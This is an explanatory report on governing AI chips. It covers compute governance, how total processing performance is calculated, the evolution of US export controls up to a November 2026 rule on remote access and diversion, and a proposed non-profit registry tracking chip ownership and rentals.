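# Export controls and a private registry of AI chip ownership

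## AI chips, who makes them, and two ways to govern them

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Other AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022. Governments treat AI chips as strategic goods because building a leading AI system requires many of them. The United States uses export controls to restrict who may buy them. These laws forbid sending certain goods to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses, without government permission. Under a separate proposal, a non-governmental body would keep a private registry, a database of the world's AI chips and their owners.

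AI chips are unusually specialized. They perform one simple operation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, an enormous number of times at once, and neural networks consist mostly of that operation. Engineers first developed graphics processors (GPUs) to draw images, but GPUs also suit this work, and the H100 is one. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind of AI chip. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, AI chips made up under 1% of high-end chips and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule aimed at them can avoid affecting phones, cars and laptops.

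Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips because the computing power (compute) required has grown faster than chips have improved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, which comes to a factor of roughly 40 to 90 over thirteen years. Developers made up much of the difference by buying more chips and connecting them. A large model does not fit in the memory of a single chip (an H100 has 80 gigabytes), so developers split it across many chips, which must be close together because slow links between them delay the whole training run. Running a finished model takes fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen per copy,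 but a popular service runs many copies at once.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting compute. AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, which a government could also try to govern. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best input to govern, and they rate each input and the trained model on four properties.

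| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the authors' judgments, not measurements, but the reasons behind the first column are concrete.

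Large clusters of AI chips are easier to detect because they use so much power. Eight H100s at 700 watts each draw 5.6 kilowatts, and the complete server around them draws about 10.2. A cluster of 20,000, the size of one that Amazon announced in 2023, needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. All the world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Satellites can pick out a building that houses a 20,000-chip cluster, but they are much worse at showing whether a building holds AI chips or the general-purpose servers that fill most large data centers. An owner could also build underground, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

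AI chips are excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using them. Two users cannot use the same second of a chip's time, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off by unplugging the network cable. A published algorithm is harder to control because anyone who has downloaded it can easily copy it. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team.

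The argument depends most on the concentration of the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, though that figure slightly overstates its position because it leaves out chips that are not GPUs. Nvidia still supplies most of the world's AI compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that Google held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, chiefly on TPUs that Google designed. Huawei also designs AI chips and sells them mainly in China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the same case for compute, but it relies on Sastry and colleagues and so adds more authority than evidence. Of the four properties, concentration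 looks the least permanent, because export controls themselves give China a reason to build its own supply chain.

### From design to disposal

Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC, a foundry, prints its circuits onto silicon with ASML's machines. For an AI chip like this, either the foundry or a specialist assembly and test company then does the packaging, which joins the processor to its fast memory in one sealed unit. Up to this point, very few companies have handled the chip. According to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could produce advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already marked each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove.

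After packaging, a server maker mounts the chips in servers, typically in sets of four or eight. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia often sells through server makers and other distributors, so it may be two or three sales away from the company that switches the chips on. Delivered servers then wait to be installed. Assuming a three-month lag, Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running.

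Once the chip is running, the data center's operator may use it or rent it out, commonly by the chip-hour. The owner may sell it when faster chips arrive. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, which leaves a large stock of older chips that are still useful and may be resold. Eventually the chip fails or becomes scrap. Any of these events can change who has the chip without the manufacturer finding out.

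### Owning, holding, renting and controlling

Several different parties can be said to "have" a chip. The owner has legal title to it. The holder has the machine containing it in its building and can turn that machine off. The renter sends work to it over a network and may never learn which chip did the work. The owner named on paper may also be ultimately controlled by another person or company, called the beneficial owner.

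Suppose a company registered in Singapore buys a thousand H100s, puts them in a data center run by a Malaysian firm, and rents them to a startup in Dubai. A holding company in Shenzhen owns the buyer outright, but the invoice names only the Singaporean company. The Shenzhen address determines how US law treats the sale, because the rules restrict sales to restricted-country companies, meaning those headquartered in China, Macau or another US arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a US rule, since rescinded, that made finer distinctions, allowing for separate companies owning the data center, guarding it, owning the servers, securing them against intrusion and using the compute.

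Most AI developers rent computing power, so the companies that own AI chips are often not the ones using them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the best-known developers of advanced models, together had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the compute in operation.

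These ownership figures are all estimates, because no public record of chip ownership exists. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's remarks to investors about its largest customers, adds analysts' guesses, and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. Meta said in January 2024 that it aimed to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of that year, but never confirmed whether it reached that number. Epoch AI groups owners it cannot identify under "Other" and does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China.

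### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

A rule about powerful chips needs a definition of "powerful". The American one is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, sets it out in a technical note to its control list. In the version printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the formula is:

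TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles this because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally matches the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it stops a chip from scoring higher just by using shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same TPP. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

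There is one trap. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. An early data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains the asterisk: the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and without it the speed is half as great. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut. So the calculation for an H100 runs:

- at 8 bits, 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832;
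- at 16 bits, 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The H100 also does 64-bit arithmetic for scientific work, at 67 trillion operations a second, but 67 × 64 is only 4,288. The chip's TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest category of control begins. Forgetting to halve would give nearly 31,700 and wrongly place the chip above the 21,000 limit in a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which offers case-by-case review of some sales to China only for chips below that limit.

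Regulators can also add up the TPP of all the chips in a building. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), one threshold in a November 2026 rule is 12 million, or about 760 H100s. TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with neighboring chips, and both affect how useful the chip is for AI. The January rule therefore sets a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

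### Permission, record, and four things to prevent

An export control applies to a transaction. When someone wants to send a chip somewhere, the rules determine whether they need a license (government permission for an export, reexport or transfer that is otherwise forbidden), and BIS grants or refuses it. A registry records who owns each chip. It lists the chip's number beside the owner's name, and the entry changes when the chip changes hands. Refusing a license stops a law-abiding seller, but granting one tells the government little about where the chip will be in two years. A registry entry might provide that information, though a registry does not by itself stop anyone from selling a chip.

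Sastry and colleagues list a chip registry among the ways to gain visibility, and export controls as a way to change how compute is allocated between countries. Under their registry proposal, policymakers would legally require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer. In the Asterisk article, a government agency is likewise the most plausible keeper, though an industry association or an independent watchdog could do the job. A private registry has no legal power of its own to make owners report, so it needs another way to get their cooperation.

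How much either instrument is worth depends on what a government is trying to prevent. Four outcomes need separate treatment.

The simplest way for a rival state to get AI chips is direct purchase, in which the state, or a company based there, orders them under its own name. The seller knows who the buyer is and can refuse.

Diversion is the transfer of a lawfully sold chip to an unauthorized place, user or use. Typically, a buyer in a permitted country takes delivery, and the chips then go on to a country where the seller could not legally have sent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The paperwork for the original sale may have been in order, so any evidence of wrongdoing lies in what happened afterward.

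A company barred from buying the chips can still use them remotely, usually by renting time in a data center abroad, so no chip has to move. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as US controls on China tightened, and that new data centers there sold compute to Chinese customers. It also suggests that some of the chips may have gone on to China. Import statistics can't show which chips were meant for smuggling and which for rental, because both look the same at the port. The law was also unclear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

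The last outcome is dangerous use by a lawful owner in a permitted country, such as training a model that can help design a pathogen or break into computer networks. The license and ownership record would both be accurate, so neither would reveal the problem. Finding out what a chip is computing is a separate and harder problem, as Sastry and colleagues explain, because the chip handles only very low-level instructions, and looking more closely can expose trade secrets and private data. At most, a regulator could use a registry to identify which owners have enough chips to be worth asking about their use.

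## How United States export controls on AI chips work

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains, require a license for some sales of AI chips abroad, depending on the chip, the destination and the buyer. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which a chip's user or purpose changes within a foreign country. A Malaysian data center that sells its old servers to a neighbor may therefore need a US license.

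The exporter checks whether the chip is powerful enough to be controlled, whether US law applies to it, whether the destination requires a license, and whether the buyer has a parent company from a restricted country. If the sale needs a license, approval depends heavily on which of three review policies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies. BIS has changed most of these steps since 2022, most recently through its rule on remote access, published on November 19, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

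### Is the chip powerful enough?

BIS's numbered list of controlled goods covers AI chips under item 3A090, which has a stricter category (3A090.a) and a milder one (3A090.b). A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the stricter category regardless of its other features. For chips below 4,800, BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives the limits of the milder category, and chips denser than those limits fall into the stricter one.

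| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Without the density test, a manufacturer could get around the TPP limit by making its chips smaller and selling more of them. If an H100 were cut into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under the limit of 4,800. But an H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. Each quarter would have the same density and stay in the stricter category.

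A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both categories if its maker does not design or market it for data centers, so many gaming chips are not covered. A covered chip is still controlled when it is built into a server. Computers containing such chips have their own number, 4A090, and BIS has added a ".z" paragraph to several other entries on the list for equipment that would otherwise fall under a different heading.

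### Does US law reach a chip made in Taiwan?

An H100 can go from TSMC's plant in Taiwan to a server maker and on to a customer in Asia without entering the United States. BIS still regulates the sale through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made item if its maker produced it directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment was made with such technology. Makers of advanced chips depend on American design software and production machinery, so the rule covers nearly all AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2024) notes that the October 2022 controls already used this method.

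The foreign direct product rule now applies to AI chips regardless of destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this worldwide scope as one of the few parts of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule that BIS kept when it repealed the rest. A covered chip also stays under US law after a foreign company builds it into its own board or server, according to National Law Review (2026).

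The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule against foreign companies. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping foreign-made sensors and automotive software to Huawei without a license, according to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026). Chips that China designs itself may also fall under US law. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" the regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. This reach depends on chipmakers needing American tools, and a chip made entirely without them would be outside the rule.

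### Where is the chip going, and who is behind the buyer?

BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the arms-embargoed countries, including China, and groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise US concerns about national security or missile technology. Exporting a covered chip to any of these countries requires a license, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, the two groups of closer partners. Exports to Macau also require a license. Since November 19, 2026, exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have required one too, unless the recipient is American-owned. The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement. Germany and Japan are in none of the restricted groups, so a German company can normally buy H100s for a data center in Frankfurt without a license.

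The exporter must then check who is buying the chips, because a sale to a restricted-country company needs a license wherever the chips are going. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS interprets this requirement to also cover chips that such a company buys indirectly, and chips going to a data center where it will be the main remote user. BIS maintains that this was always the law, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

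BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a license for goods others can buy freely. In September 2025 it extended those restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that extension two months later, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) gives January 10, 2027 as the current end of the suspension. During the suspension, unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies need a license for AI chips anyway because their parent is Chinese. The suspension matters more for subsidiaries of listed companies from other countries, such as the seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that BIS added to the list on November 23, 2026.

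A separate rule requires a license for chips going to a data center in any country if the data center rents large amounts of compute to companies from restricted countries. License exceptions let an exporter ship without applying for a license if it meets certain conditions, but few are available for AI chips.

### Which review policy applies?

An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS, which decides together with other agencies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from the position that it will refuse, and the applicant has to give it a reason not to. A presumption of approval works the other way. In a case-by-case review BIS has no declared starting point and weighs the particular sale. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review between them describe the policies after the November rule:

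| Sale | Review policy |
|---|---|
| Chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, exported from the United States to users in China or Macau, with the required certifications | Case by case |
| Other sales to China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and sales to restricted-country companies abroad | Presumption of denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Case by case |
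| Countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and the UAE | Presumption of approval |

For the five countries, BIS will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well each country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review. The last two depend on the country's government, so an individual buyer can do little to change them.

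When more than one policy fits an application, the stricter treatment of restricted-country companies applies. A Chinese company's subsidiary therefore faces a presumption of denial even in a country where BIS normally approves sales.

### How the rules reached this point

BIS imposed the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered chips going to China that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections that it could still sell in China. Chinese companies could also still buy the restricted chips through their subsidiaries in other countries.

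A year later BIS tried to close both gaps. It replaced connection speed with performance density as the second test and extended license requirements to 43 countries to stop China from getting chips through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The changes, set out in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on November 17, 2023 and for the first time required a license for companies from restricted countries wherever they were located. The existing requirements for China stayed in place, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

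Most countries could still import any number of chips, and buyers there could resell them to China or let Chinese customers use them remotely. In its last week, the Biden administration responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to export the most advanced chips to any country and, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes, divided countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import unlimited quantities unless they belonged to a company from a restricted country. Sales to arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by making security commitments to the United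 States. The rule also controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before that, after protests from industry and US partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule never took practical effect, but it remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. It had moved the license requirement for restricted-country companies out of its old section and merged it into the new worldwide requirement. Because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether it was still enforcing the older one.

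Before BIS settled that question, it loosened the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, moved some sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and names the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The applicant must also certify, with supporting data, that:

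- exports to China will not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American customers need;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves, to confirm that the chips perform as the application states.

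The applicant must name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. It picks the sample itself.

The volume cap does not set a fixed limit on the total computing power China can buy, because it applies to each product separately and rises with American sales. A company that has shipped 100,000 units of a chip to American customers can ship up to 50,000 to China, and a second qualifying chip brings a second allowance. The cap does keep China behind the United States in access to any one chip.

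Because of the testing condition, chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before going to China. Reexports straight from Taiwan still face the presumption of denial. Pillsbury reports that President Trump announced a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips at around the same time, with exemptions for chips that support the domestic supply chain. A chip imported only for testing would seem to be subject to the tariff.

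The new policy does not extend to Chinese companies outside China. An H200 for a Chinese company's data center in Shenzhen can get case-by-case review, but the same chip faces a presumption of denial if it is going to that company's data center in Malaysia. This difference makes more sense if BIS wants the chips where its certifications apply and can be checked against a known buyer than if its only concern is keeping them away from the Chinese military.

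The question about subsidiaries remained open until May 31, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. Quartz (2026) describes the doubt as whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to buy advanced chips. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had added to the confusion, although that office has no power to make BIS enforce anything. BIS added that legitimate data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, at least until further notice. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered servers as well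 as loose chips.

The guidance did not address Malaysian or Singaporean companies that bought chips lawfully and passed them on. The November 2026 rule covers them by requiring a license for the five countries where BIS sees the greatest risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of disagreement inside the government about whether to act at all. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already binding. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

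Compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, the current system leaves much more of the world unrestricted and has no country allocations. It depends on BIS having picked the right five countries, because smugglers can move to a sixth, which BIS then has to notice and add.

### One order, three owners

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan gets an order for 1,000 H100s from each of three data centers on the same street in Malaysia. One data center belongs to an American company, one to a Malaysian company and one to a Chinese company.

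The first steps give the same result for all three orders. The H100 is in the stricter category, the foreign direct product rule brings the Taiwanese sale under US law, and exports to Malaysia now require a license. The results differ only when the seller checks who owns the buyer.

| Data center's owner | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| American | No license | No license, if the seller files monthly reports |
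| Malaysian | No license | License, reviewed case by case |
| Chinese | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |

The exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent covers the American-owned data center. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) stresses that other controls still apply. If the American company planned to rent all 1,000 chips to a Chinese customer, it would be subject to the separate rule on rented compute, whose threshold is about 760 H100s.

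The November rule changes only the Malaysian company's position. The company must now wait for a decision that depends partly on how BIS rates the Malaysian government, while its American competitor next door can take delivery. The rule changes nothing for the Chinese company, and ordering H200s instead would not help it.

The three buildings might be identical, so the seller has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, often from documents that the customer provides. BIS checks ownership when chips move. If a Chinese company bought the Malaysian operator a year later, no new shipment would prompt another check, even though selling the operator the same chips would then face a presumption of denial.

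### The UAE and the chip fabricators

The United Arab Emirates has negotiated better terms than its neighbors. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), effective July 10, 2026, UAE government agencies and approved companies can receive advanced AI chips without a license. The approved companies include certain American AI companies and their UAE subsidiaries, as well as two UAE-based AI companies that must become US companies by April 6, 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Government-owned corporations do not qualify automatically. BIS also intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license, but their applications carry a presumption of approval. The rule creates something close to a list of trusted owners, though BIS can approve a company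 only if it knows who will receive and use the chips.

Some export control duties apply before a chip is finished. A Chinese designer could hire a foundry in Taiwan through a front company and describe its AI chip as something less powerful. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore told foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were data center chips in the strictest category. According to an April 2026 notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), they can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer or packager, or if the designer meets the criteria to be "authorized".

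The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers that are located in the restricted groups or the five newly controlled countries, or whose parent companies are from there. It also requires foundries and packagers to get a license, whatever the destination, before handing over a top-category chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who need individual approval because Israel is outside the groups of countries whose companies can count as authorized.

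### Knowledge, red flags and penalties

The license requirement for Malaysia applies whatever the chips are for. Other requirements depend on what the exporter knows, such as whether a data center will rent compute to Chinese companies. Under the rules, an exporter knows a fact if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out, so a seller that never asks who owns its customer is in a worse position than one that asks and is given a false but convincing answer.

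A red flag is a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before it ships. Under the November rule, there is a red flag if a foreign data center cannot or will not supply enough information about its checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. National Law Review and A&O Shearman describe this as a red flag, whereas Holland & Knight and WilmerHale emphasize that BIS will presume the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The second reading is harsher, since an exporter might resolve an ordinary red flag with evidence from elsewhere. Under either reading, shipping without a license to a customer that refuses to answer is risky.

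BIS expects exporters to keep records of these checks. In May 2025 it also published guidance on preventing diversion, and warned that a data center training AI models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country could be a sign of prohibited military-intelligence or weapons uses. An exporter can ask questions, compare the answers with other evidence and decline the sale, but none of this gives it the power to search a building.

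The fines can be large. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip production equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines worth about $126 million to a Chinese company on the Entity List. It had shipped them to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the penalty is its second highest ever and the maximum the law allowed, at twice the value of the goods. Bosch's $36 million fine was only half the value of its shipments. Bosch had reported the violations itself and cooperated with investigators, so a company that discovers it has made an illegal sale has a good reason to report it.

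Cadence, which sells software for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million for exports to Chinese organizations that develop military supercomputers, and to forfeit $45 million under an agreement with the Justice Department. None of these three cases involved AI chips, but the same penalties apply to AI chip export violations. Willful violations are also crimes, punishable under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation.

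The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put foreign companies that take part in evasion on the Entity List, which threatens their future supply even if they have no American assets to seize. In the November rule, BIS says that if a country's government tolerates evasion, it will consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower place for that country in the US system of country groups.

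### What allied governments control

Among allies' controls, Japan's and the Netherlands' matter most here, but they restrict chipmaking machines. According to Mondaq's account of the October 2023 rules, the United States added equipment to its own list, apparently to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions. The Dutch controls are especially important because of ASML's lithography machines.

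The United States has imposed most of the restrictions on selling finished AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association described the October 2022 controls as unilateral, and the foreign direct product rule lets the United States apply them to a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia. BIS therefore relies on governments that did not write the rules. For example, to check whether the chips it licensed are still in a warehouse in Johor, BIS needs either the owner's consent or Malaysia's help.

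## How a private registry of chip owners would work

*OHGOOD* (Jones, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan for a private registry. The Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD) would be an international non-profit that records who owns and who rents each AI chip, from the factory to the scrapyard.

Jones wants to fill a gap in earlier ideas for policing AI training. Some would have each chip save snapshots of its work so that a developer can later show inspectors that a training run followed the rules. But a developer could pass that inspection with its declared chips and do a forbidden run on chips the inspectors didn't know about. To prevent this, somebody has to know how many chips the developer has.

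### From the factory to the first owner

The registry would cover chips that could feasibly do a significant part of the work of training a high-risk model. Jones leaves the exact line open and warns that companies may work around it, as Nvidia did with the H800. One reason to include borderline chips is that the registry can easily drop a chip it turns out not to need, but will struggle to trace one it left out at first. But a shorter list would mean less work for manufacturers and owners, whose goodwill the registry needs because it has no legal powers. The US limits on TPP and performance density would be an obvious place to start, since exporters already have to calculate both measures.

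The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier and sends the registry that identifier with a description of the chip. Most AI chips already have serial numbers, but Jones wants a stronger identifier that is hard to remove, ideally because removing it would stop the chip from working. It should also be hard to forge, because an owner with convincing fakes could show them to an inspector while the real chips ran somewhere else. If software can read the identifier, the registry can also make cheap remote checks between in-person inspections.

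Cryptography can prevent forgery. The manufacturer stores a secret key in a protected part of the chip. To test the chip, the registry sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the registry checks the signature. Someone who copies the serial number onto another chip can't produce that signature. A separate security chip that does this costs under a dollar, while an AI chip sells for $40,000 or more. But an owner could move a separate security chip to another board, so the key needs to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Sastry and colleagues also mention the physically unclonable function, which uses a chip's physical quirks as a fingerprint. They consider it an open question how to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip.

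Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined forger, and they estimate that a secure identifier would take one to three years. Many AI chips already have some version of a secure identifier, but it is unclear how well these would resist an attack by a government, the opponent Scher and Thiergart have in mind. Jones would start with today's serial numbers and improve them later, which seems reasonable for a registry aimed at ordinary resellers but much less so for one that has to detect cheating by a government.

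A chipmaker might also make chips without reporting them. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips" and think they are unlikely because so few plants can make a competitive AI chip. Instruments on the production machines, or records of the materials a plant buys, could reveal undeclared output.

Chips that already exist are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept a central record of them. Scher and Thiergart would look for them through self-reporting, intelligence operations and whistleblowers. A non-profit has no intelligence service, so at first its register would probably cover new chips well and old ones badly. The gap would matter less as the older chips became outdated.

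### Sales, rentals and losses

When a chip changes hands, the buyer has to confirm the transfer, perhaps within seven days. Otherwise, a company that had smuggled a chip could escape blame by claiming to have sold it. Jones would prefer both sides to confirm, which catches mistakes and could make the seller liable for a false entry. A buyer could prove possession by installing the chip and having it sign a message, but a wholesaler that never unpacks its stock can't reasonably do that for thousands of chips. In the middle of the supply chain, the registry would therefore depend on statements from the two companies, which could confirm a false transfer if they were colluding.

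Each company would have to open an account with the registry and declare its beneficial owner. The registry would probably run its know-your-customer check at that point, to avoid repeating it at every purchase. As with export controls, a single check would miss a later takeover, so the registry would also need members to report changes in their ownership.

Because most AI developers rent their compute, OHGOOD would also record rentals. Customers often rent by the hour and could not fill in a form each time, so a customer would authorize its cloud provider once to post rentals to the customer's registry account, much as people let one website act for them on another. The registry would keep only a brief entry for each low-risk rental, with enough detail for someone to investigate later.

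*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes customer checks as technically simple for a single cloud provider. They are harder when a customer spreads its work over several providers or countries. A shared registry would help because it would list all of a customer's rentals under one account, unless the customer had opened several accounts through front companies.

Owners would also report chips that were destroyed, damaged beyond use or stolen. A smuggler could send chips to China and report them as destroyed. Jones expects few honest reports involving large numbers of chips, because the chips are valuable and owners who upgrade will usually sell the old ones. Intelligence agencies are an exception, since they may destroy hardware to protect the data in its memory. But if a company reported shredding 500 working H100s, the registry would have good reason to investigate.

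### Leaving the register, and reading it

Some chips that can train AI models also run video games or render films. Under Jones's proposal, the registry would stop tracking a chip once it went to a low-risk owner, judging the risk by the type of chip, the number bought and the buyer. It would ignore the sale of a single gaming card but might track an order for several thousand. It would also look more closely at a buyer that used a vague name, paid in an unusual way or had recently bought a lot of memory, network cards and server motherboards. For chips it stopped tracking, the registry would keep a reference to the sale, such as the retailer's order number, in case they later turned up in a training cluster. A large AI company that bought one of these chips secondhand would have to register it again.

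This exemption gives smugglers another loophole, because a retailer could report a thousand sales to gamers and send the cards elsewhere. Jones proposes auditing large retailers to catch this. A registry limited to data center chips would avoid most of the problem and most of the intrusion on private buyers.

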